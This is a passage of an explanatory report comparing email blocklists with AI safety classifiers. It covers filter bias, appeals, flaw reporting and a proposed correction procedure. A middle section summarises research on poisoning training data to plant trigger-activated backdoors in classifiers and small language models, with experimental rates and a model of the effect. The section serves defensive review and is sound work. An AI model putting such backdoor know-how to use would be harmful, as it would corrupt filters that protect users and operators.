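Some of the bias comes from the people who label training data. In the 2019 study, labellers who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Raising the threshold for a flag doesn't remove the bias. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model and found that at every threshold it flagged one group more than another for saying the same thing.

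Identity terms cause a similar problem. If most training examples that contain the word "gay" are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* traces this finding to 2018 but gives no error rate for it. Today's safety classifiers may handle dialect and identity terms better, but TRACE and BabelSafe don't show whether they do, because they report results by language and not by dialect or group.

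### Corruption through contributed training data

Careless contributors do less damage than one might expect. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a small classifier that lost only about 0.8 points of F1 for every 10% of training labels changed at random, and still scored 81% with 30% of them wrong. Random mistakes largely cancel out because they push the classifier in different directions.

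An attacker would bias a classifier's mistakes in one direction. They might do this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoor in a safety classifier could let one spammer's posts through or flag every post that mentioned a rival. This would be capture, much like getting a competitor's mail server onto a DNSBL by sending mail to the blocklist's spamtraps.

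Adding good data to a training set can strengthen the effect of bad contributions instead of diluting it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". When they added the patch to other digits, which had never carried false labels, the classifier misread 9.8% of them as 7. That share rose to 60.5% when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. The classifier almost never made this mistake on digits without the patch.

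In the false examples, the patch always appeared on a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier could associate the label "7" with either the patch or the shape of the digit. The clean images showed the same shapes with their proper labels, so only the patch could explain the false label. The classifier misread patched digits from 0 to 4 almost every time with or without the clean images, but adding them made the backdoor spread to other digits.

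Clarke and colleagues also propose a simple regression model of the effect. The expected strength of the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With completely unrelated clean data, it stays at 3%.

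The researchers found a similar pattern in their language models. They trained one on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German 72% of the time, but only when the user's name was the one in the poisoned examples. In a more worrying experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under a particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction hardly changed.

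None of these experiments used a safety classifier, and the language models had only 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their small size is less reassuring for community projects than for large companies, because many open safety classifiers are about that size or smaller. However, most of the experiments used a low-compute form of training that adjusts a small set of added parameters. When the researchers trained all of one model's parameters, the backdoor usually faded later in training. Nobody yet knows how well the effect would carry over to a working safety filter.

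### What review can and cannot catch

Reading contributions would have exposed the false digits, because a reader can tell a 3 from a 7. It would also catch most crude attempts to corrupt a safety classifier, such as a batch of threats labelled "safe". It would not have exposed the number lists, which looked ordinary. That experiment depended on the same base model producing the poisoned data and learning from it, but an attacker could meet that condition if a community classifier were built on a public model, since anyone can download the model.

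Clarke and colleagues' results show that testing a stranger's batch by training a model on it alone can miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is combined with the rest of the data. Testing the finished classifier on ordinary examples can also miss the backdoor, because the classifier behaves normally unless the trigger is present, and reviewers don't know what the trigger is.

Reviewers can look for poisoning indirectly. In the number experiment, the effect vanished in all nine settings where the researchers removed the names from every example. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the data's source, such as templates and tags, before mixing sources. They have not tested this as a defence, and it would fail if the trigger were an ordinary word that the classifier needed to read. Reviewers could also search each contributor's batch for words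 or formats that are rare in other contributors' batches. The effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples, so limiting how much one person can contribute should help, though that person could open several accounts.

The most direct check is to retrain the classifier without one contributor's data and see which verdicts change. The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* classifier took eight hours to train on two high-end chips. Repeating that for 100 contributors would take more than a month on the same hardware, and reviewers would still need test examples that happened to contain the trigger. Retraining is more practical after someone reports a suspicious pattern, if the project recorded who supplied each example.

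Projects can also ask strangers for less, such as ratings, which Bielik Guard collected from volunteers. Other raters can outvote a dishonest one, and a rater can't plant a trigger in the text unless raters also choose what goes into the collection.

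## Which blocklist lessons carry over to AI filters

Shared blocklists and AI filters have run into the same four problems, though not equally badly:

| Case | False positives | Appeals | Capture | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | Blocked bystanders on purpose | Some email bounced | One board member could undo a grudge | Full list under non-disclosure |
| ORBS | Relays that sent no spam | Companies went to court | Alleged private quarrel | Disappeared in 2001 |
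| SPEWS | Spammers' neighbours | Nobody to contact | Impossible to check | Anonymous operators |
| UCEPROTECT | Whole networks | Pay or wait | Fees reward wide entries | Few servers rely on it |
| Osirusoft | Every address, at closure | Operator hung up on a caller | Inherited SPEWS's choices | Failed overnight |
| Spamhaus | Rate unpublished | Free, but Spamhaus decides | Researchers triggered entries | Long record, secret evidence |
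| Block Bot | Vague third level | Evidence on request | Two moderators per block | Published criteria |
| Good Game Auto Blocker | Onlookers | Refused or ignored | Author chose the exceptions | Trade body withdrew its link |
| The Bad Space | Bug listed harmless servers | No clear process | Two sources per entry | Damaged by one dispute |
| Bluesky's own labels | Many "rude" labels | Slow corrections | Company has the final say | On by default |
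| C4's word filter | Harmless pages, some dialects | None | Few outside changes accepted | Public list allowed an audit |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Depends on the policy | Left to deployers | OpenAI controls the weights | Readable policy |
| Falconsai's image classifier | Apparently art and medicine | Complaint open for months | Training images unpublished | Heavy use, little evidence |

Most email operators at least heard complaints, but none of the operators in the three AI cases at the bottom lets people appeal when a filter blocks their text or pictures.

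### Who finds out about a mistake

A server's owner can look up its entry on a DNSBL, but an AI filter's decision applies to a single request, which doesn't appear on any list. The person who wrote the request may see a refusal, but usually can't tell whether it came from the model's own training, an input classifier or an output classifier. If the filter was applied to the training data, there is no refusal, and the model lacks information it should have.

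Deployers often can't tell why a filter made a decision. *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a paper from a November 2024 meeting held by Mozilla and Columbia University, compared 20 content filters and found only two that gave reasons for their decisions. Classifiers that take a policy as input have since improved on this, but the reasons they give don't always reflect how they reached the decision.

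The harm from a bad AI filter rule is also spread more thinly. A blocklist entry could threaten a whole business, which is why e360 spent five years in court over one. Someone whose question a chatbot refuses will usually reword it or give up. If a badly written rule refuses 2,000 harmless questions a month and one person in 200 reports it, the operator receives ten reports and may treat them as ten small grievances, though another 1,990 people had the same problem. An operator should therefore treat each report as a sample of a class of requests. That is rarely necessary with a DNSBL, where the owner of a listed server normally complains about that server.

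Chatbot deployers should be more willing to fix filtering mistakes than subscribers to the Twitter blocklists were, provided that users can report the mistakes. Subscribers to Good Game Auto Blocker had no reason to care about the strangers it blocked, but a person whom a chatbot refuses is the deployer's own user, and perhaps a paying customer.

### Correcting one mistake can create others

How much a correction disturbs depends on the kind of filter:

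| Kind of filter | How to correct a mistake | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| DNSBL | Delete the entry | Nothing, if it covers one sender |
| Word list | Delete the word | Every text that contains it |
| Classifier that reads a policy | Edit a sentence | Similar requests, and perhaps some unrelated ones |
| Older classifier | Relabel examples and retrain | Any verdict |
| Trained refusals | Train the model further | Any answer |
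| Filtered training data | Restore the text and train again | The whole model |

Retraining is riskier than deletion because the parameters that produce a wrong verdict also help produce correct ones. There is little direct evidence of how often repairing a safety classifier breaks something else, but some related results are worrying. Harmless training data can weaken a model's trained refusals, and training meant to improve HaloGuard 1.0's coverage of other languages also made it flag harmless Chinese text.

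Average error rates can hide this. The filter in the worked example near the start wrongly flagged 1,980 of 99,000 harmless requests. Suppose retraining fixes 500 of those mistakes and introduces 500 others. The false-positive rate is still 2%, but about a quarter of the requests the new version wrongly flags were allowed before. To notice this, the operator has to compare the old and new verdicts request by request.

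A deployer can avoid retraining a classifier by putting a short list of exceptions in front of it, much as some companies exempted MIT from the ORBS list. This works well for mail servers, which keep the same address from one message to the next, but badly for questions, because the next person will word the question differently. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* points out that a classifier may need retraining anyway when the text it receives drifts away from the text it learned from.

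Editing a policy comes closest to deleting a blocklist entry, although the deleted-rule tests showed that a classifier may ignore the edit.

### Old copies stay in use

Deleting a DNSBL entry soon corrects the mistake for every subscriber, but a downloaded classifier keeps making the same mistakes until someone installs a new version. If an operator publishes a better version and 10% of the deployers still using the old one switch each month, 28% will still be using it after a year. Downloads of Falconsai's original image classifier suggest that the real figure can be much higher.

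Slow updates also protect deployers. Joe Jared stopped many people's mail by changing a single record, and nobody can do that to a classifier that runs from a deployer's own disk. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* lists this protection against unexpected updates as a benefit of open tools.

When a classifier reads its policy as text, the deployer can compromise by keeping the same weights and fetching only the new policy, which is short enough for a person to read. Switching to it automatically would give the operator the kind of power Jared had, since one bad sentence could make the classifier flag everything. It would be safer to run the new policy on saved requests first and switch if the results look sensible.

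A deployer can also leave the filter off altogether, and no procedure for correcting it can change that.

### What a missed request costs

Mail administrators had good reason to let doubtful messages through, because a recipient can deal with spam in a few seconds but could lose a job over a missing message. An AI filter that misses a request for help with a weapon may contribute to people's deaths, so it can be worth accepting many more false positives.

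Let $M$ be the average harm prevented by blocking a harmful request, and $F$ the average harm of refusing a harmless one. If a share $s$ of flagged requests is really harmful, blocking every flagged request does more good than harm when

$$sM > (1-s)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{M}{F} > \frac{1-s}{s}$$

The fraction on the right is the number of false refusals for each harmful request stopped. For the filter in the worked example, it depends on how common harmful requests are:

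| Harmful share of requests | False refusals per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 22 |
| One in a million | About 22,000 |

If losing a real message is 100 times as bad as receiving spam, then $M/F$ is 0.01, and about 99% of an email filter's flags have to be right. For a weapons filter, $M/F$ could be enormous, and the filter might be worth having even if nearly all its flags were wrong. *Deep Ignorance* used this reasoning to remove documents that its classifier rated only slightly suspicious.

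But $M$ also depends on how likely the refusal is to prevent the harm. Suppose the harm would be a million times as bad as a false refusal, but refusing has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing it, because the person can look the answer up or use another model. Then $M/F$ is 1,000. That ratio justifies the filter if one request in 1,000 is harmful, but not if only one in a million is.

The email standard is therefore a reasonable guide for most of what safety classifiers flag, such as insults or questions about sex, but a poor one for the most dangerous subjects. Medicine is harder because both kinds of mistake can hurt somebody. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* warns that a chatbot's standard refusal can do harm in a high-risk situation. It also argues that nobody can decide how much risk is acceptable without knowing what the system is for.

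### Reporting a mistake today

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant how much paracetamol is dangerous, because a patient may have taken too much. The hospital runs an open-weight model and screens questions with gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that applies policy text from a community project. The classifier labels the question "self-harm", and the nurse gets a standard refusal.

The nurse has no obvious place to report this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four, run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accept reports only about the company's own systems. The other eight accept reports about any AI system but belong to security agencies, incident databases and similar bodies, which few nurses will have heard of. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the survey did not know about the existing channels either.

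The systems also differ in how much information they require. One of OpenAI's forms has four required fields, while the one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has about 20. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Eight coordinate with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The researchers consider AI flaw reporting decades behind flaw reporting for ordinary software.

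Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, is meant to reduce the work. A reporter fills in six required fields and can fill in up to 30 in total. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other software can read, and the reporter can keep it or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. The researchers revised the design after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. They have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

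FLARE-AI accepts a very wide range of flaws, including behaviour that breaks an unwritten policy or has some other undesirable effect, so a false refusal arguably qualifies. But the form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Those questions suit cases where an AI system has done something dangerous. The nurse would probably answer no to all three, unless the delay had already hurt the patient.

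Deciding who should receive the report is a bigger problem. OpenAI trained the classifier but did not write the policy, and it can't change the hospital's copy of either. The report has to reach the hospital, which can change its settings that day, and the community project, which can correct the policy for everyone else. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws spreading between AI products to future work. Still, sending one report to several recipients is the right idea, and it would have helped Twitter users who were wrongly added to one blocklist and then copied to others.

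### A proposed procedure for the nurse's question

The procedure proposed below combines practices from the blocklist cases with newer ones from AI. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | In the nurse's case | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Report form | The nurse answers six questions, and the hospital's software adds the technical details | FLARE-AI, and the appeal that bounced off MAPS's own list |
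| Recorded reason | A log names the part of the system that refused, the label and the policy version | Block Bot's saved tweets |
| Two reviewers | A community moderator and a pharmacist both look at the question | Block Bot's rule for new entries |
| Reply deadline | First reply within two days, decision within seven | The 2012 code of practice for email blocklists |
| Changed policy sentence | The policy allows such questions on services for clinical staff | gpt-oss-safeguard |
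| Rerun of past test cases | The new policy judges 300 saved requests and the nurse's question | OpenAI's policies for protecting teenagers |
| Dated release | The new text carries a date and a note of what changed | Old entries that survived in copied Twitter lists |
| Expiry date | Reviewers look at the sentence again within a year | Automatic expiry on email blocklists |
| Shutdown plan | Deployers get a month's warning, and the last version stays online | Osirusoft and SORBS |

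The form must not pass through the filter, because the nurse's report will contain the question that the filter blocked. The hospital's software should add the model, its version and the time of the request to the report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need such details, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name. The nurse should be able to remove anything that identifies the patient.

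Colleagues should be able to file reports on a nurse's behalf. In a three-week trial described by Geiger, the non-profit Women, Action, and the Media (WAM) reviewed harassment reports for Twitter. Only 43% came from the people being harassed, and most came from bystanders or people the targets had authorised. A busy nurse may likewise leave the report to a ward manager.

The log has to record which part of the system refused. If the classifier refused, the reviewers can delete the suspect sentence from its policy and rerun the question. If the label changes to "allowed", they have found the cause. If it doesn't, the classifier is probably relying on something it learned in training, and a new sentence may not help. If the model itself refused, editing the classifier's policy won't help, and the hospital needs a different model or further training. The procedure works best for mistakes that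 come from the policy.

Block Bot let a single moderator remove an entry. That was sensible for a list of people, since a wrong removal meant at worst more abuse from one account. Loosening a rule about overdoses affects everyone who asks a question the rule covers, some of whom may be in danger, so it should take two reviewers, one of whom should know about medicines. If they disagree, the shared policy stays as it is, and the hospital can still change its own copy.

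Lewis and Sergeant recommend that a blocklist with manual removals have several administrators, so that requests don't wait while one person is on holiday. A filter project likewise needs a substitute for each reviewer. Even a two-day reply is far too slow for the nurse's patient, so the refusal itself should give the number of a poisons information service or the hospital pharmacy.

Suppose the old policy told the classifier to flag any question about how much of a medicine would injure a person. The reviewers could add:

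> On services that only clinical staff can log in to, questions about toxic doses, symptoms and treatment are allowed. Still flag any message in which the writer plans to harm someone or themselves.

A public chatbot should not use this wording, because the same question may come from someone considering an overdose. The project should offer it as an optional addition for hospitals. Deleting a wrong entry from a DNSBL is normally right for every subscriber, but a correction to a policy may suit only some deployers.

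OpenAI publishes a file of test cases with each of its policies for teenagers, so developers can rerun them after an edit. The nurse's project should do the same and add every mistake it corrects. Its file should also include messages that the classifier must still flag, since a policy that allowed everything would pass a test made up only of false refusals. If none of 300 past verdicts changes, the edit could still alter up to about 1% of verdicts on similar requests (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 50 cases, the limit is about 6%. Deployers should add their own cases, because a hospital in Lagos and one in Leeds will receive different questions.

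Dates on releases let a deployer see which version it has and go back to the previous one. When blocklist operators find a fault in their own system, Lewis and Sergeant ask them to remove even slightly doubtful entries, stop whatever produced them and explain on their website what happened. A policy project can do most of this by withdrawing the faulty release and telling deployers to return to the previous one. The Bad Space took about a week to fix its programming error, and going back to the previous day's list would have been quicker.

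Permissions and restrictions should expire differently. If a permission such as the nurse's sentence lapsed automatically after a year, the false refusals would return. Reviewers should reconsider it when it is due to expire, and it should stay in force until they decide. A restriction written in a hurry, for instance against a new kind of scam, should lapse automatically unless someone renews it, as most spam entries do.

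If the project closes, its last policy should remain available with a clear notice that nobody maintains it. Deployers can then keep using it while they look for a replacement. The project should also keep control of its web address, so that nobody else can publish a policy there and have hospitals fetch it.

### Does openness help attackers?

The proposed procedure publishes far more than Spamhaus does. An attacker could read the policy, look for gaps and follow each correction.

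Secrecy is less useful for an open classifier than for Spamhaus, though. Spammers who want to find out what triggers an entry have to send mail and risk having their addresses blocked. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can guess at a policy and test many wordings against it in private.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* compares open AI tools with open security software. It quotes CISA, which reports that security specialists generally think publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get them anyway. The comparison is fair for the tools themselves but weaker for individual flaws. Software companies can usually release a fix before they describe a flaw. If a filter project publishes a dangerous request that its classifier missed, deployers still using the old version remain exposed. If 10% of the remaining deployers updated each month, 73% would still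 be exposed after three months.

Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central store of reports on unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping the reports, but a project that reviews mistakes has to keep some record of them.

False refusals are much safer to publish than missed requests. An attacker learns little from hearing that a filter wrongly blocked a nurse. The correction is more useful to an attacker because anyone can claim to be a nurse, so the new sentence depends on the hospital's login and not on what the user writes.

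Lewis and Sergeant ask blocklist operators to publish the intent behind their criteria but not the exact algorithms and data, and they note that abusers may exploit a policy that is too explicit. A classifier that takes a written policy as input needs explicit wording, so a filter project that uses one can't follow this advice completely. It could publish the policy, the reasons for each change and the number of mistakes it has found, but withhold the dangerous requests its filter has missed and some of its test cases. A confidential auditor could check the withheld material. Keeping test cases secret also prevents anyone from tuning a classifier to pass them.

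This still gives attackers some help. Letting outsiders find mistakes is probably worth that risk for rules about insults or medicines, but it may not be for rules about biological weapons, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and few outsiders are competent to review the rules.

### Who would do the work?

WAM received 811 reports in its three-week trial, or about 270 a week. If a filter project received that many and two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every report, the reviews would take 180 hours a week, which is four and a half full-time jobs. Grouping reports about the same policy sentence would greatly reduce this workload, but a popular filter could receive far more reports.

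Volunteers have struggled with smaller workloads. Zhang and colleagues describe the burden on Mastodon moderators and their risk of burnout, and note that manual review delays updates to Seirdy's Tier-0 list. IFTAS tried to relieve moderators of some of this work but ran out of money.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* suggests that volunteers could help vet incidents involving open models, but warns that participation can turn into exploitative free labour. Research on blood donors that the paper cites found that offering money can reduce participation, so payment is not a simple answer. Geiger raised a related concern that in WAM's trial, a non-profit did a lot of work that ultimately benefited Twitter.

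False reports would add to the load. One moderator Zhang and colleagues interviewed described groups of users reporting queer people's accounts in large numbers until a platform banned those accounts. People could similarly flood a filter project with complaints to get a rule tightened or loosened. Reviewers should judge the disputed request once, however many people report it. The number of reports can help them choose what to look at first, but it shouldn't decide the outcome.

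A small project should probably maintain one policy on a subject its members know and promise only what it can deliver. Telling people that a reply takes a month would be better than promising one within seven days and ignoring them. A project with a hundred deployers could also charge them a modest fee to pay a part-time reviewer. The 2012 code of practice would allow this, and an operator paid by hospitals would have no financial reason to block nurses.

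### Would a company or a public body do it better?

Companies have the money and the engineers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* puts private investment in AI in the United States at $67.2 billion in 2023, compared with a French plan to spend 2.5 billion euros on public AI research. Spamhaus shows that a professional operator can be more reliable than a group of volunteers. Also, only the organisation that trains a classifier can easily fix its weights.

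A company may also want to avoid embarrassing headlines more than it wants to help nurses, which gives it a reason to prefer false refusals. Competition could push it the other way, since customers leave a chatbot that refuses too much. Outsiders can't easily tell which pressure is stronger if the company keeps its error rates private.

A public body could require replies by a deadline and handle material that volunteers should never see. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, even though possessing the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI does not accept such material and refers people who have it to the proper authorities. Public bodies are also better placed to check tests about weapons.

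National bodies would be a poor choice for most other rules. David Post's argument for preferring MAPS to a law against spam applies here, because a government can force people to comply. They would also disagree with each other about sex, religion and politics, and a deployer with users in 50 countries could not follow them all.

Dividing the work makes more sense. Companies can train the classifiers and repair their weights, public bodies can handle weapons and illegal images, and groups with specialist knowledge can maintain the policies on their subjects. A hospital pharmacists' association would probably write a better rule about overdoses than OpenAI or a group of general volunteers would.

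It is hard to get a company to act on what outsiders find. WAM passed 161 of its 811 reports to Twitter, which took action on 55% of those. WAM could argue for the rest, but Twitter decided. A community that reviews mistakes in a company's classifier will depend on the company in the same way whenever a policy edit isn't enough to fix them. Before volunteers start work, the company should agree to answer their reports by a fixed date and to give reasons when it refuses to fix a mistake.
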